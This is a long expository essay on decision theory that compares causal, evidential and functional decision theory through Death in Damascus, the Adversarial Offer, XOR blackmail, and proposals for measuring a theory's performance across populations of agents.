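A CDT agent doesn't pay the dollar for the coin, and so gives up about half a million dollars on average. By its calculation, the coin is worth the average of staying and fleeing, minus a dollar, and an average can't be higher than the better of the two. Once its beliefs have settled, it values the coin at $499,499 and picking a city itself at $499,500. *Dicing with death*, a blog post on Ahmed's case, gives the same explanation for a completely undecided agent. Each city already seems to offer a 50% chance of survival, so paying for another 50% chance seems pointless.

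The agent has no false beliefs. It knows that it will die without the coin and has an even chance of surviving with it, but it doesn't use those probabilities when it evaluates its options. Levinstein and Soares find it hard to believe that even committed causal theorists would refuse the coin in real life.

In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu (2018) defends CDT against the case and notes that, like many alleged counterexamples, it features an adversary with "fantastic predictive power". But the coin is worth buying even if Death predicts only slightly better than chance. Suppose he is right 51% of the time, whichever city the agent chooses. An agent that stays then survives 49% of the time, which is worth $490,000, so buying the coin raises its expected payoff by $9,499. A CDT agent still refuses the coin, by the same reasoning about averages.

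The same mismatch lets someone take money from the agent directly. A LessWrong page called *Death in Damascus* adds a $1 ticket that pays $11 if the agent survives, and the agent must choose a city and decide whether to buy the ticket at the same time. A CDT agent that doesn't revise its beliefs while deciding buys the ticket. Once it has chosen a city, it realizes that the ticket is worthless and will sell it back for one cent, losing 99 cents. Deliberating until its beliefs settle doesn't prevent this, because at 50.05% the ticket still seems worth about $5.50.

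### The Adversarial Offer

In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) replace Death with a seller who wants to make a profit. A buyer can buy one of two boxes for $1, or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy. Her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer knows all this, and he has no way to randomize that she can't foresee.

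The box the buyer chooses holds money only if the predictor was wrong. He loses $0.25 on average (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25), so an EDT agent buys nothing.

A CDT agent does buy a box. Let p₁ and p₂ be its probabilities that the seller predicted it would buy box 1 or box 2, and p₀ its probability that she predicted it would buy neither. These add up to 1. Box 1 holds money unless she predicted that the agent would buy box 1, and likewise for box 2, so

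- P(money in box 1) = p₀ + p₂
- P(money in box 2) = p₀ + p₁

The two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, which is at least 1, so at least one of them is a half or more. The box with that probability seems to the agent to be worth at least $1.50, so the agent expects to gain at least $0.50 by buying it. As soon as the agent has paid, it agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty and worth only $0.75.

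The seller's predictions can be much less accurate. If she is right about a buyer's box with probability ½ + ε, she can put any sum between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) in the boxes and still make a profit. At 55% accuracy, for example, she could use $2.10. The CDT agent then expects to gain at least 5 cents but loses 5.5 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this to rock-paper-scissors, in which most people follow patterns that an opponent can exploit. By October 2020, one online program had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61% more often than it lost.

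They also describe a version in which the loss is certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will cancel the offer if he pays her $0.20. A CDT agent on Monday treats its choice on Tuesday as just another fact about the world. It foresees that it will buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so it pays the $0.20. It could have kept all its money by refusing both offers. Philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. The loss doesn't depend on the seller knowing more than the buyer, because someone else could make the prediction and fill the boxes without telling her what is in them.

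Oesterheld and Conitzer think that FDT agents also decline to buy a box. This is clear if the seller has an accurate model of the agent, because the agent's decision then determines what the model does. It's less clear if she relies on how similar customers behaved in the past. Neal points out that an FDT agent might or might not regard those customers' choices as tied to its own. If it doesn't, it will do the same calculation as a CDT agent and buy a box.

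### Losses the agent could have declined

A predictor that punishes a decision procedure leaves some agents poorer than others, but she can't get them to pay to take part. An X-user who knows the X-punisher's rule won't spend a dollar to open a box that is sure to be empty. A CDT agent that expects box B to be empty won't pay more than $1,000 to play Newcomb's game. An FDT agent won't pay to play the game in which it has to press a different button from its copy, because it knows it will lose. The buyer in the Adversarial Offer also knows the rules and could walk away, but he pays a dollar for something that is worth 75 cents on average.

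Oesterheld and Conitzer note in a footnote that the recipe for punishing any theory X doesn't produce a case where the X-user could lose nothing but chooses to lose money. They also point out that someone who thinks one-boxing is rational might still be content to follow CDT because Newcomb's problem hardly ever comes up. But people who can predict CDT agents have an incentive to set up the Adversarial Offer.

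A voluntary loss is also better evidence against a theory by the usual standard, because it is less likely if the theory is good. An agent that follows X loses to the X-punisher whether or not X is a good theory. But the buyer loses because of how CDT evaluates the boxes, and a theory that evaluated them correctly wouldn't lead to that loss.

But it isn't always clear what an agent could have kept. In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz discusses a case of Gallow's with three boxes in a circle. The agent takes a box and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the box after it, and a $100 debt in the box before it. Whether or not the agent expects to swap, the next box is worth $100 more than the one it has, so a CDT agent swaps. If the predictor is infallible, the CDT agent ends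 up with an empty box and loses $60. An EDT agent keeps its first box and breaks even.

This loss also looks voluntary. Schwarz replies that the predictor gave the CDT agent a worse box to begin with, one containing a $100 debt, and that keeping it would have cost the agent more. The same dispute arises in Newcomb's problem but not in the Adversarial Offer, because a buyer who declines the offer keeps exactly what he had, whatever the seller predicted. The CDT agent also disapproves of the purchase, both on Monday and immediately after paying, whereas a CDT agent that has taken both of Newcomb's boxes is glad that it did.

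### Replies for causal decision theory

If an AI buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its source code, she can run the program and see what it does. This makes it hard for a causal theorist to deny that anyone can predict a CDT agent well enough to exploit it, at least when the agent is an AI. Neal argues that a related problem involving Newcomb's boxes and insurance can't arise. He wonders whether his argument also applies to the Adversarial Offer, but leaves this open.

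Giving the buyer a coin that the seller can't predict doesn't protect every CDT agent either. Under ordinary CDT, tossing a coin between two boxes is never better than buying the better of the two, so an agent may still break ties predictably. The seller could also empty both boxes whenever she sees the buyer toss a coin. Tossing it would then *cause* the buyer to lose his dollar, so a CDT buyer wouldn't toss the coin and would buy a box as before.

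The agent doesn't solve the problem by deliberating until its beliefs settle. Suppose it becomes equally confident that it will buy box 1 and that it will buy box 2. It then calculates that each box has at least an even chance of holding money, so buying either one still looks better than buying nothing. If the seller can foresee which box the agent will take, the agent still loses an average of 25 cents.

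Schwarz's better proposal is that an option is rational only if it maximizes expected utility at the moment of choice. The agent then can't settle on box 1, because box 2 would look better as soon as it did, or on buying nothing, because both boxes would then probably be full. Schwarz thinks the agent should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the agent's indecision will end, the agent gains at least 50 cents on average, more than an EDT agent gets by walking away, and has no reason to pay the $0.20 on Monday.

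If the agent can foresee how her deliberation will end, no choice or state of indecision is stable. Schwarz sees no appeal in the view that buying a box is then correct. He thinks not buying is intuitively better, but he could understand the view that the norms of rationality don't settle the matter. He also thinks it may be reasonable to pay the $0.20 if you know that you are inclined to do something stupid on Tuesday. This defends Monday's payment. Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that the problem is Tuesday's choice, since an agent that followed EDT on Monday and expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would pay too. But Schwarz's reply gives a predictable agent no guidance in a situation where declining is safe and buying loses money on average.

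Another idea is to refuse the deal in advance. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a "policy-CDT" agent, which acts on the plan it would have committed to before its first decision. On Monday, planning to refuse both offers is better than paying to cancel, so this agent never pays the $0.20. But the seller made her prediction on Sunday, and a plan made on Monday can't affect it. So by causal reasoning, the best plan on Monday is to buy one of the boxes, and the agent still loses 25 cents on average. By CDT's own standard, resolving not to buy helps only if the agent does it before the seller makes her prediction.

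Policy-CDT is also sensitive to irrelevant details. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans the agent's brain on Friday, and the agent faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. On Thursday the agent would have committed to one-boxing, so on Saturday it takes one box. Without the peppermint, it would have had no decision to make before the scan, and it would have taken both boxes.

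Oesterheld and Conitzer briefly mention a more promising repair, which is to let the agent use several sets of probabilities at once and judge each option by the set that is worst for it. The buyer might consider one set on which box 1 is probably empty and another on which box 2 is. Each purchase then has an expected loss under one of the sets, so he buys nothing. The same rule deals with Ahmed's coin. If Death might be in either city, staying is worth $0 at worst and fleeing −$1,000, but the coin is worth $499,499 wherever he is. The agent buys the coin and still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing is $1,000 better under every set of probabilities.

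The Adversarial Offer and the coin are strong evidence against judging acts by a single probability that ignores what the act indicates, but much weaker evidence against two-boxing. Oesterheld and Conitzer call the offer "devastating" for orthodox CDT. They say a causal theorist has to either modify the theory substantially, for instance by using multiple sets of probabilities, or give up the principle that one shouldn't choose an act when another has better effects in every case.

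Levinstein and Soares attack this principle directly in *Death on Olympus*. Immortality is worth $1,000, and travel between Damascus and Aleppo is free. For $1,001 the agent can instead climb Mount Olympus, where someone who dies gets a conversation with the gods worth $1,501. Dying there is therefore worth $500 overall and surviving there is worth −$1. Wherever Death is, both cities are at least as good for the agent as the mountain, and at least one of them is better:

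| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Agent in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Agent on Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Levinstein and Soares conclude that every standard version of CDT forbids the climb. Each city beats Olympus in all three columns, though not by the same margin in each, so the conclusion holds. Even the version with several sets of probabilities forbids the climb. A CDT agent goes to one of the cities and dies with nothing, while EDT and FDT agents climb and get $500. But nobody takes money from the CDT agent here, and a causal theorist who accepts leaving Newcomb's game with $1,000 can defend going to Aleppo in the same way.

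### XOR blackmail

EDT agents buy the coin and decline the Adversarial Offer, but another kind of predictor can take their money. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an AI that has grown rich on the stock market. An AI researcher known for honesty has its source code, can predict how it will react, and uses a message about a possible scandal to extract money from it.

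Yudkowsky and Soares retell the story with termites. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has an infestation, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if she has no termites and will pay on getting the letter, or if she has termites and won't pay. The letter explains this rule. The case is called XOR blackmail, after the logician's "exclusive or", which means one or the other but not both.

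| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| Agent who would pay | no letter, loses $1,000,000 | letter, loses $1,000 |
| Agent who would refuse | letter, loses $1,000,000 | no letter, loses nothing |

An EDT agent who gets the letter pays, because it can then be sure that the house has no termites, whereas refusing would tell it that the house does. A CDT agent refuses because paying doesn't remove termites. An FDT agent refuses because its decision affects whether the letter comes but not whether the house is infested.

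Suppose that 1% of houses have termites, and compare 1,000 people who would pay with 1,000 who would refuse. Ten people in each group have termites. The other 990 payers get letters and send $1,000 each, so payers lose an average of $10,990. Refusers lose an average of $10,000. (The formulas in *Cheating Death in Damascus* also charge $1,000 to payers with termites, who never get a letter. That would make the payers' average $11,000, but refusing is better either way.)

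If we count only the people who get a letter, the result is reversed. The 990 payers lose $1,000 each, and the ten refusers lose $1,000,000 each. An evidential theorist can call this the right comparison, because the agent already has the letter when she decides. Critics of EDT will reply that paying doesn't cause the payers' better results, because the predictor writes to payers only when their houses are sound and to refusers only when theirs are infested. The case is therefore evidence against EDT only if we may count people who never got a letter.

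A good reason to count them is that an EDT agent would do so herself before the post arrives. At that point she expects to lose $10,990 if she will pay and $10,000 if she will refuse. If she knows that she will pay if a letter comes, she would give up to $990 to have her post stopped, although she could simply throw the letter away. This resembles the CDT agent's payment on Monday. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a similar agent who pays $1 to avoid learning what is in Newcomb's opaque box, because she would take both boxes if she knew.

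Oesterheld and Conitzer think EDT's changes of mind are easier to defend than CDT's. They list XOR blackmail among the cases where EDT is inconsistent over time, but they defend such inconsistency because something happens to change the agent's evidence. In XOR blackmail the letter arrives, whereas nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday in the Adversarial Offer. An EDT agent who has paid the blackmailer is also content with her choice, because she now knows that her house is sound, while the CDT buyer regrets his purchase at once. XOR blackmail is therefore weaker evidence against EDT than the Adversarial Offer is against orthodox CDT.

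Still, the usual ways of repairing EDT don't stop it from paying the blackmailer. Eells's defence in the smoking case relied on the agent's self-knowledge, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent pays even if she knows herself perfectly and already expects to pay. She refuses only if she gives paying a probability of zero, in which case she can't consider what paying would indicate.

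### Paying for better news

Lewis complained that EDT recommends managing the news, or acting to get good signs instead of good results. Isaacs and Levinstein think that XOR blackmail supports this charge, but they offer a case with no blackmailer or unusual predictor. Kidnappers toss a fair coin and will free John if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before he finds out the result, he goes through two rounds in a cell with a light, and he forgets the first round before the second. In each round, the light is green with 90% probability if the coin landed heads and red with 90% probability if it landed tails. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. He knows that he will make the same decision every time he sees red.

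John sees a red light. If he is someone who doesn't pay, the chance that he will be tortured is 90%. If he is someone who pays, he may have rigged the red light himself, so it is a less reliable sign of tails, and the chance falls to about 87%. Isaacs and Levinstein get this figure by varying the brightness of the lights, which avoids a dispute about how to treat repeated experiences. John cares far more about avoiding torture than about keeping a dollar, so according to EDT he should pay.

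Paying doesn't protect anyone. The kidnappers torture about 500 out of 1,000 people, whether those people always pay or never do. The 1,000 non-payers see about 1,000 red lights in all, and 900 of these come before torture. The 1,000 payers see about 1,090, and 945 of these come before torture. Payers do better only if we count red lights instead of people, because they have paid for extra red lights, which lower the share that come before torture.

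An evidential theorist can't object here that we are comparing people with different opportunities, since a fair coin decides everyone's fate and John's decision doesn't affect who gets a warning before the first round. Ahmed has replied to the general charge that EDT recommends burying one's head in the sand. He says a theory might do this in several senses, and he prefers to reserve the accusation for theories that recommend manipulating one's beliefs directly, such as by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine, which EDT doesn't recommend. Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pill, but they reasonably answer that John is still wasting his dollar.

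EDT's defenders could add a rule that an agent may choose only an option that still looks best once it knows it will choose it. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that this would plausibly stop John from paying, but they reject such rules because the rules sometimes forbid every option. This one does so in the Adversarial Offer, where knowing it will buy one box makes the other look better to the agent, and knowing it will decline makes both look worth buying.

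## How should the performance of a decision theory be measured?

Causal, evidential and functional decision theorists can each point to cases where their own agents do better, but they measure performance differently. As Schwarz describes it, Yudkowsky and Soares judge whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how good it is for the agent. This measure isn't neutral between the theories, because an agent that can't see into box B has to evaluate its options by an expectation, and each theory calculates that expectation differently. Here are the three expectations for Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, with the same sums as before. The causal row assumes an agent that expects to take both boxes, and *v* is what the agent's chance of avoiding cancer is worth to it.

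| Expectation | One box | Two boxes | Refrain | Smoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential: E(U \| Act = a) | $990,000 | $11,000 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Causal: E(U \| do(Act = a)) | $10,000 | $11,000 | v | v + $1,000 |
| Functional: E(U \| do(F = a)) | $990,000 | $11,000 | v | v + $1,000 |

By definition, each theory recommends the act with the highest figure in its own row. If we score the theories by one theory's row, that theory can't lose, so we learn nothing from the result. The blog post *Decision Theory Anti-realism* concludes that there is no well-defined fact about which theory is better, and compares the dispute to an argument over the best programming language. But people can often settle that kind of argument once they've agreed what the program is for.

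Counting the dollars that agents receive helps a little, because it can expose a theory that relies on a false belief. For example, followers of a hypothetical "genetic decision theory" regard anyone with the same genes as the same agent. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, a follower assumes that his identical twin will do whatever he does, so he cooperates and expects $1,000,000. If the twin follows CDT, the twin defects and the follower gets nothing, when he could have had $1,000 by defecting. He does badly even though his choice was the best one by his own theory's expectations. But counting dollars doesn't determine whose winnings to average, or what to change and what to hold fixed when we compare two theories.

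### Making a whole population follow one theory

Sjölander complains that decision theorists often claim one theory outperforms another without defining what it means to perform well. He suggests taking the point of view of a policy-maker who could get a whole population to follow a given decision theory, for example through education or regulation. The policy-maker wants to know which theory would make people best off on average. The measure is

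E(U(d)),

the average utility that would result if everyone followed theory *d*. It rates theories instead of acts, and it applies the same standard to all of them, however their followers reason.

Sjölander calculates it by describing a decision problem as a list of equations. Each equation gives the value of one variable, such as whether a person smokes, in terms of its causes and some background factors specific to that person. The variables include the person's decision theory and their model of the world. To find out what would happen if everyone followed CDT, we delete the equation that determines people's decision theories, set that variable to CDT for everyone, and recalculate every variable it affects.

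He makes two assumptions:

1. People have accurate models. A follower of EDT knows how utility actually varies with the act in the population, and a follower of CDT knows what average utility each act would cause.
2. A person's decision theory affects their utility only through the act it leads to. In symbols, U(a, d) = U(a) for every act *a* and theory *d*.

The second assumption would fail if, say, following CDT made people so introspective that they became unhappy, whatever they ended up doing.

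Given both assumptions, CDT does at least as well as EDT. All followers of EDT consult the same facts about the population, so they all do the same thing, as do all followers of CDT. By the second assumption, a theory's score is then the average utility that would result if everyone performed the act it recommends. CDT recommends whichever act makes this average highest, so EDT can match CDT's score but not exceed it.

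Suppose 20% of people in the smoking lesion problem have the lesion. The overall chance of avoiding cancer is then 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 79.4%, regardless of who smokes. The average payoff is $794,000 if everyone follows EDT and refrains, and $795,000 if everyone follows CDT and smokes.

An evidential theorist can fairly object to this comparison because the correlation EDT's followers rely on comes from the existing population and would disappear once everyone followed EDT and refrained. Sjölander admits that his first assumption has a "touch of circularity" for EDT, since the act depends on an expectation that already refers to the act. He answers that a person's model exists before the act and helps cause it. That deals with the circularity but doesn't give the evidential theorist a reason to use a correlation found in other people.

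CDT's win also holds only among theories that recommend the same act to everybody. Suppose 70% of people would be better off smoking and 30% would be better off not smoking, and score each person 1 for the better option and 0 for the worse. If everyone follows CDT as Sjölander defines it, everyone smokes and the average score is 0.7. He proposes a "personal decision theory" on which people maximize their own utility instead of the population's average. With accurate models they all choose correctly, and the average is 1. He proves that under the two assumptions no theory can do better. This is less surprising than it sounds, because people with accurate models know exactly what each act would bring them. Many causal theorists would probably say that CDT already requires agents to use whatever they know about themselves.

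### When the theory affects the prediction

Newcomb's problem violates the second assumption. A predictor who watches people's eye movements or brain activity may pick up signs of how they make decisions. If so, getting people to follow a different theory changes what she predicts, and therefore what she puts in box B. This happens before anyone takes a box, so the effect on their winnings doesn't go through their acts. The proof that CDT does at least as well as EDT no longer applies, so we have to calculate the averages directly.

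Let *x* be the small prize in box A and *z* the large one that may be in box B. Under theory *d*, let P(two | d) be the proportion of people who take both boxes and Q(two | d) the proportion whom the predictor expects to take both. Everyone who takes both boxes collects *x*, and everyone whom the predictor expects to take one box finds *z*, so

E(U(d)) = x × P(two | d) + z × (1 − Q(two | d)).

Followers of CDT all take both boxes. Followers of EDT all take one, provided the predictor is accurate enough. This gives

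- CDT: x + z × (1 − Q(two | CDT))
- EDT: z × (1 − Q(two | EDT))

Write Δ for Q(two | CDT) − Q(two | EDT), which is how much more often the predictor would expect two-boxing if everyone followed CDT. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves x − zΔ. So CDT beats EDT when

Δ < x/z.

With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold is 0.001. Suppose first that the predictor relies on people's age and education, and that their decision theory barely affects her predictions. She would expect two-boxing from 50.04% of the population if everyone followed CDT and from 50% if everyone followed EDT, so Δ is 0.0004. CDT's followers average $1,000 + $499,600 = $500,600, and EDT's followers average $500,000. Now suppose she can read people's reasoning and expects two-boxing from 99% of CDT's followers and 1% of EDT's. Δ is then 0.98, and the averages are $11,000 for CDT and $990,000 for EDT.

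The same threshold determines whether EDT recommends one-boxing, but EDT applies it to a different quantity. EDT's followers take one box when the predictor expects two-boxing more often from two-boxers than from one-boxers, by a margin above x/z. That margin is a correlation in the existing population, whereas Δ is the effect of changing people's theories. The correlation can be high even when Δ is zero. For example, Cassandra predicts people's choices from their field of study and is right about 99% of the public, so the correlation is 0.98. But converting philosophy students to EDT wouldn't change what they study, so it wouldn't change her predictions. A population that took one box because of her record would be $1,000 per person worse off than one that took both.

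Sjölander doesn't discuss FDT, but his result covers any theory whose followers all take one box, given an assumption described below. FDT should do well by this measure. Its followers take one box when the prediction depends on the output of their procedure, and they should ignore Cassandra's record for the same reason they smoke in the smoking lesion. If they can tell which kind of predictor they face, they take one box roughly when Δ is large and both when Δ is small.

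A causal decision theorist can accept all of this. The policy-maker is reasoning causally about which theory to promote, and promoting one-boxing causes the predictor to fill more boxes. If she changes people's theories after the predictor has left, Δ is zero and CDT does better. So a causal theorist can agree that it would be good to have a population of one-boxers and still think that each of them chooses irrationally once the boxes are in place.

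### Same act, same prediction

The measure doesn't by itself rule out scenarios in which agents earn less because of their decision procedure rather than their choices. Suppose the predictor can identify followers of CDT and expects 99% of them to take both boxes, but finds followers of personal decision theory harder to read and expects only half of them to do so. If everyone in both groups in fact takes both boxes, CDT's followers average $11,000 and the others average $501,000, a gap of $490,000 that comes from the predictions and not from any difference in choices.

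Sjölander notes that followers of one theory might be more "opaque" to the predictor, but assumes they are not. He stipulates that if two theories lead everyone to the same act, the predictor expects two-boxing equally often under both. This stipulation distinguishes his version of Newcomb's problem from one where the predictor punishes agents for using a particular decision procedure. It plays the same role as the requirement that agents who choose alike should fare alike, except that it concerns averages over a population. Under this assumption, every theory that makes everyone take one box scores the same as EDT, and every theory that makes everyone take both scores the same as CDT.

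Without it, the policy-maker can still use E(U(d)) to decide which theory to promote, but she is in the same position as the engineer who avoids building FDT agents because she knows someone will punish them.

Some theories prescribe choosing at random, and their followers can average more than followers of either EDT or CDT. If followers take both boxes with probability *p*, and the predictor then expects two-boxing from a proportion q(p) of them, the average is x × p + z × (1 − q(p)). A small increase in *p* raises this average as long as it raises q(p) by less than x/z times as much. For example, suppose the predictor fills the box for anyone who is at least as likely to take one box as two. If a theory's followers all toss a fair coin, they all get the box filled, and half of them also collect the $1,000. They average $1,000,500, $500 more than people who always take one box. Nozick's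 rule that the box stays empty for anyone who randomizes would remove this advantage.

### Many problems at once

So far the population has faced one problem. To compare theories more generally, we have to combine results from several problems, and there are two main ways to do it.

One approach is to look for a theory that never does worse than its rivals. In *Problem Class Dominance in Predictive Dilemmas* (2014), Daniel Hintze says that one decision procedure dominates another if it performs well on all the problems where the other does, and also on some where the other does badly. He argues that timeless decision theory, the forerunner of FDT, dominates CDT and EDT in this sense. This approach doesn't require anyone to say how common or important each problem is. But a single loss rules out dominance, and if each theory wins on some problem, dominance doesn't rank them. FDT loses to CDT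 in Newcomb's Revenge, so it can't dominate CDT unless some definition of fairness justifies leaving that problem out of the class.

Hintze also measures performance as expected utility *before* the agent enters the problem. In the termite blackmail case, for example, this measure includes the people who never got a letter from the blackmailer. A defender of EDT may refuse to count them, so the measure isn't neutral.

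The alternative is to weight each problem by how likely the agent is to meet it. This always produces a ranking, and it takes account of the stakes. Suppose an agent will meet two kinds of Newcomb predictor. A fraction *w* of them read its reasoning, with a Δ of 0.98, and the rest go by facts that its decision theory doesn't affect. Always taking one box gains $979,000 with the first kind and loses $1,000 with the second, compared with always taking both. It comes out ahead if

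w × $979,000 > (1 − w) × $1,000,

so it is enough for about one predictor in 980 to be a mind reader. If *w* is 1%, always taking one box is worth $8,800 more per game than always taking both. An agent that can tell the predictors apart does better still. It takes one box with the mind readers and two with the others, and gains $9,790 per game over the agent that always takes both. In this small class, its policy also dominates both of the simpler ones.

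A switching rule for every problem would identify the kind of problem the agent faces, then apply whichever theory does best on it. Such a rule fails in cases like Newcomb's Revenge and against a predictor who checks whether the agent uses it.

Researchers could also compare decision theories by experiment. They could place agents that follow different theories in a simulated world of predictors and stranded hitchhikers and see which end up richest, much as Robert Axelrod ran tournaments for programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma. This would be a good way to catch mistakes about what a theory recommends, but the winner could depend on how many of each kind of predictor the designer chose to include.

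Real frequencies would be better, but they may depend on which theory the agents follow. Few people would bother to set up the Adversarial Offer in a world without CDT agents. If CDT agents became common and each met a thousand such sellers a year, they would each lose about $250 a year at 25 cents a time, and a survey of the problems people faced beforehand would have missed the offer. Parfit's driver is an opposite example, since people who reliably pay may get into more cars. An engineer therefore has to estimate which problems her agent will meet *given* the theory she installs. This is a second way for a theory to affect utility without changing the act. Sjölander's formal treatment covers single decisions by people who act independently and leaves such interactions for later work.

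### Testing theories like medicines

In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) gives a more general argument for judging theories by their results. He thinks a decision theorist should work like a pharmacist who tests which drugs cure a disease. He would start with the results and look for principles afterwards, whereas the usual method is to derive a theory from principles that seem self-evident.

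He takes an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. Two people in separate rooms each say "heads" or "tails", and both win a prize if they match. The payoffs don't favour either word, so under orthodox game theory they should pick at random, and they match half the time. In practice a large majority of people say "heads". If 80% do, two strangers match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). It's hard to derive "say heads" from axioms about rational choice, but it would be strange to call it a worse rule than picking at random.

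Greene argues that one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about what an experiment on Newcomb's problem should vary. If we vary the act and hold the contents of the boxes fixed, two-boxing does $1,000 better, whether the boxes are opaque or transparent. If we vary the decision theory and let the predictor respond, theories that recommend one-boxing do better in both versions. EDT recommends one-boxing when the boxes are opaque and two-boxing when they are transparent, which fits a third kind of study that only records which acts go with which results. On this account, one can favour one-boxing and still care only about causal effects.

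Nozick's original story says that you have enormous confidence in the predictor, but that confidence doesn't determine what anyone would win. To measure performance in a thought experiment like this, Greene writes down what the agent believes, imagines a situation in which the true chances match those beliefs, and works out each theory's average result there. This removes the effect of false beliefs. He also assumes unlimited thinking time, unless the aim is to find a theory for agents with limited abilities. In that case, one fixes the agent's abilities, the time allowed and a set of problems, and looks for the theory with the best weighted average result.

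Greene's last condition is that rewards and punishments must not essentially refer to the agent's decision theory. If a demon kills people who use CDT, he says, this doesn't count against CDT, just as a flu treatment isn't refuted if it does worse than a placebo because someone poisoned every patient who took it. The analogy works well for scenarios that punish a decision procedure, but it doesn't obviously exclude Newcomb's Revenge, where the demon doesn't care which theory the agent follows. A success-first theorist therefore still has to decide how much weight to give Newcomb's Revenge. Greene suspects that no theory is best in every acceptable case.

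Greene varies theories instead of acts because he finds it odd to regard rationality as a hindrance. If people have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, we might expect the most rational ones to do best. A causal theorist will answer that one-boxers were lucky to find a full box. The drug analogy can't settle that dispute, because a pill doesn't affect patients' earlier health, but an agent's theory may well affect what is in the box, even though the contents are fixed before the act.

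The success-first approach gives clear verdicts on particular proposals. Greene sets two basic tests for a success-first theory: its followers should take one box in Newcomb's problem, and they should smoke in the smoking lesion. Edward McClennen proposed that agents should stick to resolutions they have actually made. His agents take one box if they hear about the prediction in time to make a resolution, but in the usual story they hear too late and take both. Christopher Meacham's "cohesive" theory avoids this by telling the agent to do what it would have bound itself to do before it had any evidence. On a causal reading, that choice depends on how likely the agent would then have thought it that the prediction was still in the future. If it put this probability below about 0.001, it would choose to take both boxes, and nobody knows how to assign the probability. Greene suggests that FDT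 may solve the problem because it doesn't refer to times.

That would take FDT beyond Greene's standard, though. He starts each experiment at the moment when the agent can adopt a decision theory. If the predictor filled the boxes before the agent was born, no theory the agent adopts can affect them, and he says such a case tests whatever produced the agent instead. Yudkowsky and Soares would still have an FDT agent take one box in that case, if the prediction came from an accurate model of the agent.

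### Is winning enough?

In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) think people who work on AI safety rely far too much on the argument that one decision theory is better than another because it gets more utility. They describe a pervasive feeling that one can choose between decision theories this way. They consider several things "winning" might mean, and argue that it either permits a very wide range of beliefs and decisions or quietly substitutes some other goal for our own.

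Good performance might mean avoiding sure losses. Everyone agrees that an agent shouldn't pay to cancel an offer it could have declined. But an agent that avoids sure losses can still have almost any prior beliefs about predictors. Two such agents might disagree about whether a mind reader or a Cassandra filled the boxes, and so choose differently.

Good performance might mean doing well in the long run. An agent that tries several methods and keeps the ones that work will often approach the best possible results eventually. This requires many attempts, results the agent can observe, and mistakes it can recover from. But Clifton and DiGiovanni are mainly interested in decisions about advanced AI, where a single mistake could be permanent.

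A decision theory's performance might also mean its record of success so far. That record is useful only if the same causes will operate next time. Trusting your gut may work for judging people's characters but not for picking shares, and we know this because we have some idea why. If our only reason to trust that explanation were its own past success, we would need a further reason to expect that success to continue, and so on.

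Finally, people sometimes say a theory "wins" when it does what they already think is right. For example, many readers feel that refusing to pay the termite blackmailer is winning. This intuition about the correct choice may be a good one, but it isn't a measurement of the theory's performance.

Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that we also need principles we accept for reasons other than performance, such as Occam's razor, which favours simpler hypotheses. They prefer to suspend judgement where such principles don't settle a question.

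One reply is that hardly anyone believes avoiding sure losses is enough to determine what to do. Defenders of this criterion use it to eliminate bad theories, which doesn't require it to identify a single best one. An agent that pays $0.20 to escape an offer it was free to refuse has shown a fault, whatever we think about priors. This is a good defence of modest arguments from performance, but those who make it give up the claim that we can simply choose the theory that gets the most utility.

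A one-boxer might reply that Newcomb's problem requires no weighing of outcomes, because with a perfect predictor one-boxers always get $1,000,000 and two-boxers always get $1,000. A causal theorist agrees about these results and disputes only what a two-boxer would have got by taking only one box.

Someone with a definite purpose already has a measure of performance. The policy-maker, for example, wants a high average, and once she knows Δ, she can calculate whether to promote EDT or CDT. Clifton and DiGiovanni can answer that she has to estimate Δ and how often each kind of predictor occurs, and that she can't base those estimates entirely on performance.

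However, she may not need a precise estimate. Suppose she knows only that between 0.05% and 5% of predictors read people's reasoning. At the bottom of that range, always taking one box is $510 worse per game than always taking both, and at the top it is $48,000 better, so she can't rank the two policies. But people who can tell the predictors apart, and who take one box with those that read reasoning and both boxes with the rest, do better than people who follow either policy at every point in the range.

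## Can a good disposition require an irrational choice?

Derek Parfit, who came up with the case of the driver in the desert, argued that a disposition can be well worth having even though it leads to irrational choices. If he is right, causal decision theorists can consistently promote one-boxing in a population while calling each one-boxer irrational, though they may sound evasive when they recommend a disposition and then criticise people for acting on it. A predictor scenario could then show which disposition is more beneficial without showing which choice is rational.

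### Rational irrationality

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) adapts an example from Schelling. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. Giving in is also dangerous, because the robber may kill the whole family to stop them from reporting his car. The man swallows a drug that makes him temporarily insane. Threats and torture no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality", since taking the drug was rational but what the man does under its influence is not.

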